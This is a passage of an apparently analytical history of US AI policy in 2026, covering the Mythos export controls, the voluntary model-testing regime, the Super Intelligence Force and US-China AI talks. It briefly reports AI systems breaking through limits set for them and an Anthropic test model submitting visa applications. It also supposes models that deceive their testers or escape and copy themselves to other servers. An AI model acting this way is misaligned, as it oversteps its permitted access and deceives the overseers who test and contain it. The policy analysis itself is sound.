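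The office and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of party. Its tests could address either danger, depending on which models officials chose and what they looked for.

### What the AI Action Plan says on both dangers

Three of President Trump's advisers signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Most of the plan is about winning the AI race. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers, more AI in the armed forces, and exports of American AI to allies. On China, it proposes stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including technology to check where a chip is, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

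The plan addresses the control of AI in a short section on research. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on interpretability, ways to control AI systems, and protecting them from attack. The plan also calls for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and for agencies to prepare for AI incidents.

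They justified the research as NSCAI had in 2021, arguing that soldiers can't rely on a system they can't predict. They did not discuss a system that resists correction. A good research program would still help with that problem, since researchers would use many of the same methods. But the plan set no budget or deadline for the research, and no company had to wait for the results before training a stronger model.

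### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. When the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models on government work. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was still before two federal courts in April, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre.

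In his January strategy, Hegseth had already objected to suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives. Both men saw a danger in a private company deciding what American forces may do with a technology those forces depend on.

A general could reasonably worry that a supplier would switch off a system in the middle of a war because of a disagreement over its use. But a customer who dislikes a contract usually chooses another supplier. The Pentagon went further and restricted what its contractors could buy.

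Anthropic's two exceptions, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, concern different dangers. In mass surveillance, the American government would be misusing AI. An autonomous weapon might kill the wrong people because its software fails, or escalate a fight before a commander can stop it. Neither danger requires an AI system with its own aims, so the dispute is weak evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about misalignment.

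The government's action against Anthropic is evidence of what a company can lose by insisting on limits. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work a day later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company has less reason to insist on limits if it expects a competitor to take its place.

### The June 2026 order

That April, Anthropic had revealed that its new model Claude Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws that hackers could use. The White House drafted an order under which the government could examine such models early, and planned a signing ceremony for May 21, but Trump called it off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he would do nothing that might endanger America's lead.

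Fear of losing the lead in AI led Trump to weaken the order, which he signed in private on June 2. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to test a model, but the final order allowed 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had asked for 14 days.

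The order itself, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the procedure:

1. Government testers measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), by long custom a serving general or admiral, decides whether it is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
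4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and power companies can repair their software first.

All of this was voluntary, and Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed one without a new law or an existing authority that the order does not cite.

The procedure is meant to prevent cyberattacks, and the order does not mention loss of control. The procedure would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its testers. The two dangers overlap somewhat, because an AI system trying to copy itself onto other computers would probably need to break into them. But a hacking test measures only whether a model could break in, and finding out whether it would try takes other tests.

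### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick, that required a license before any foreigner could use Fable or Mythos. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

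According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and a company had warned officials. Schneider identified the person who called officials as Andy Jassy, a former member of NSCAI who was by then chief executive of Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

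Lutnick relied partly on the 2018 export control law and partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The danger he named was therefore misuse by foreign states. Mayer Brown considers that concern plausible, given what the models could do. But it calls a worldwide ban on those grounds unprecedented, because the rule concerns particular countries and the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The department had also for years advised companies that using software over the internet does not count as an export.

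Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and could get similar results from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said recalling every model with such a flaw would stop nearly all new releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process. Some critics had little sympathy because Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous to release widely.

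In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He said in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear which changes had persuaded him.

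Here officials put a safety concern ahead of America's lead for eighteen days. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such steps could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The episode is strong evidence that Washington does not always put the race first, but it is not evidence that Washington fears loss of control, because Lutnick's stated concern was who might use the models.

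An export control applies when something reaches a foreigner. If a model escaped from an American laboratory's test environment and copied itself to servers in Ohio, no foreigner would have received anything, so the Commerce Department would have no obvious power to act. Officials who want to stop a dangerous model quickly therefore have a reason to describe it as a foreign threat, which they have the legal authority to address.

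### Voluntary tests that companies could hardly refuse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of approved partners and waited until July for permission to release it widely. The company said this should not become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, and in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called the framework a licensing system in all but name and feared that a president could use it to favor some companies and punish others. His think tank is close to the Democrats,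 but McGuire, a former career official who worked on chip controls under Biden, also told Schneider that the order had turned out to be mandatory in practice.

McGuire was more sympathetic to the officials. He said they had recognized a real problem but were reacting to it chaotically. He used the episode to argue for a large lead over China, because good rules take time to write and a country that is barely ahead has to improvise them. This is a more modest version of the argument that a lead gives a country time, because it does not depend on any company agreeing to stop work. But McGuire also said that the Biden administration had spent a year discussing a single rule on AI exports, which is longer than the three-to-nine-month lead that American models have in recent estimates.

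He also pointed out a contradiction in the policy. For two weeks, Canadians could not use the American models, while loopholes let China get the chips used to make such models.

### The incidents of July and August

OpenAI disclosed the first of that summer's AI security incidents on July 21, and more disclosures followed in August. In these incidents, AI systems had broken through limits that people set for them. Conner called them "rogue model hacking incidents". The legal research group LawAI and the think tank CSIS held a panel that discussed them as failures to contain AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

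The incidents were closer to what safety researchers had feared than anything in Danzig's paper or the 2021 commission report. No enemy had given the orders, and the systems were not simply mistaking a pipe for a rocket launcher. The systems got past limits but did not escape permanently, and people were able to discover and report what had happened.

The government learned of such cases mainly because companies chose to disclose them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and for investigators who could examine serious cases. Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Biden's order had required companies to report the results of their safety tests, and officials might have learned of dangerous behavior earlier if a similar requirement had been in place in 2026.

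### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, as the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the group deals only with systems far more capable than people.)

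Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's leaders put more emphasis on safety. They warned AI companies that the government would not tolerate late notice of incidents or failure to correct them, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The first case they took up was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

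The group adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Michael was to build a system for companies to report break-ins, hacks and failed safeguards to the government.

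Loss of control had become one of three official subjects, which was more attention than the June order gave it. But the group's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Without them, a company that hides an incident risks angering the president but may not break any law. The president's anger was still a serious threat after June, when Lutnick had shown how quickly the government could close down a product.

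### Who these officials were

| Official | Earlier career | Role in 2026 | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth | Army National Guard officer; television host | Defense secretary during the Anthropic dispute | Moving too slowly; suppliers' limits on military use |
| Emil Michael | Uber executive; briefly a Pentagon aide | Pentagon technology chief; a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Slow adoption; later, break-ins and failed safeguards |
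| Howard Lutnick | Head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald | Signed the June 12 letter | Foreign intelligence services using American models |
| Scott Bessent | Hedge fund manager | Treasury secretary; led the talks with China | Misuse by non-state groups; misunderstandings with China |
| Jay Clayton | Corporate lawyer; head of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Late reports of AI incidents |
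| Andrew Ferguson | Lawyer; state solicitor general | Federal Trade Commission chairman; helps lead the force | The same, in a joint statement |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Head of the federal personnel office; helps lead the force | The same, in a joint statement |

Vice President JD Vance, a Marine veteran and former technology investor, is also a member of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kupor's former firm funded the campaign against California's AI safety bill in 2024.

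Hegseth and Vance had served in the armed forces, but nobody in this group had spent a career on defense or intelligence policy, as McGuire and Robert Work had. Career specialists at the NSA and elsewhere probably did much of the work, but people from finance, law and technology investment made the public decisions. In 2026 they responded to dangerous models without the preparation that CSET, NSCAI and RAND had offered an earlier group. They may have acted because Mythos and the summer's incidents were hard to ignore, which would suggest that events can change policy faster than a network of experts can.

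### Talks with China before 2026

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration acknowledged that serious risks could come from "unintended issues of control" as well as from deliberate misuse, but it committed neither country to any specific action.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI risk in their first government talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra, the official most closely associated with the chip controls on China, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

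The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had seen climate talks. The United States treated it as a specialized discussion of safety and national security.

The United States and China did better on the narrower subject of nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that people must keep control of any decision to use them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended such a commitment in 2021. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and there was no way to verify compliance.

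### The 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would agree on practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was vital that the United States stay ahead, and that China wanted to talk because of the U.S. lead. China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue on May 19 (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

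Keeping terrorists from using AI is an easy subject for rivals to discuss, because neither has to give anything up. But administration officials had wider concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* cites a newspaper profile of Bessent that described a standing effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that the governments did not define an incident or say what each would tell the other. At the same time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*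 (2026).

Danzig proposed in 2018 that the United States and its opponents tell each other about accidents, and this channel is the closest they have come to doing so. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes and starts breaking into American power companies. A quick call from Beijing could keep Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the call would also reveal how capable the agent was and which safeguards had failed. China might stay silent and hope to fix the problem first, and an American government would face the same temptation. Defining in advance what each side must report would make staying silent riskier.

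Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would address loss of control more directly than any agreement they had made on nuclear weapons. Each side could help the other detect deceptive models without revealing how to build more capable ones, though some tests would also reveal what a country's own models can do.

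After the summit, Bessent announced a different result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and it addresses the worry that respondents to the 2026 survey ranked highest, fighting that moves too fast for commanders. But Voice of America reported that it was not in any written statement from the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

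Danzig argued in 2018 that a person can take part in a decision without having much control over it. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would satisfy Bessent's description. The understanding may change little on the American side, because Pentagon policy has called for human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012.
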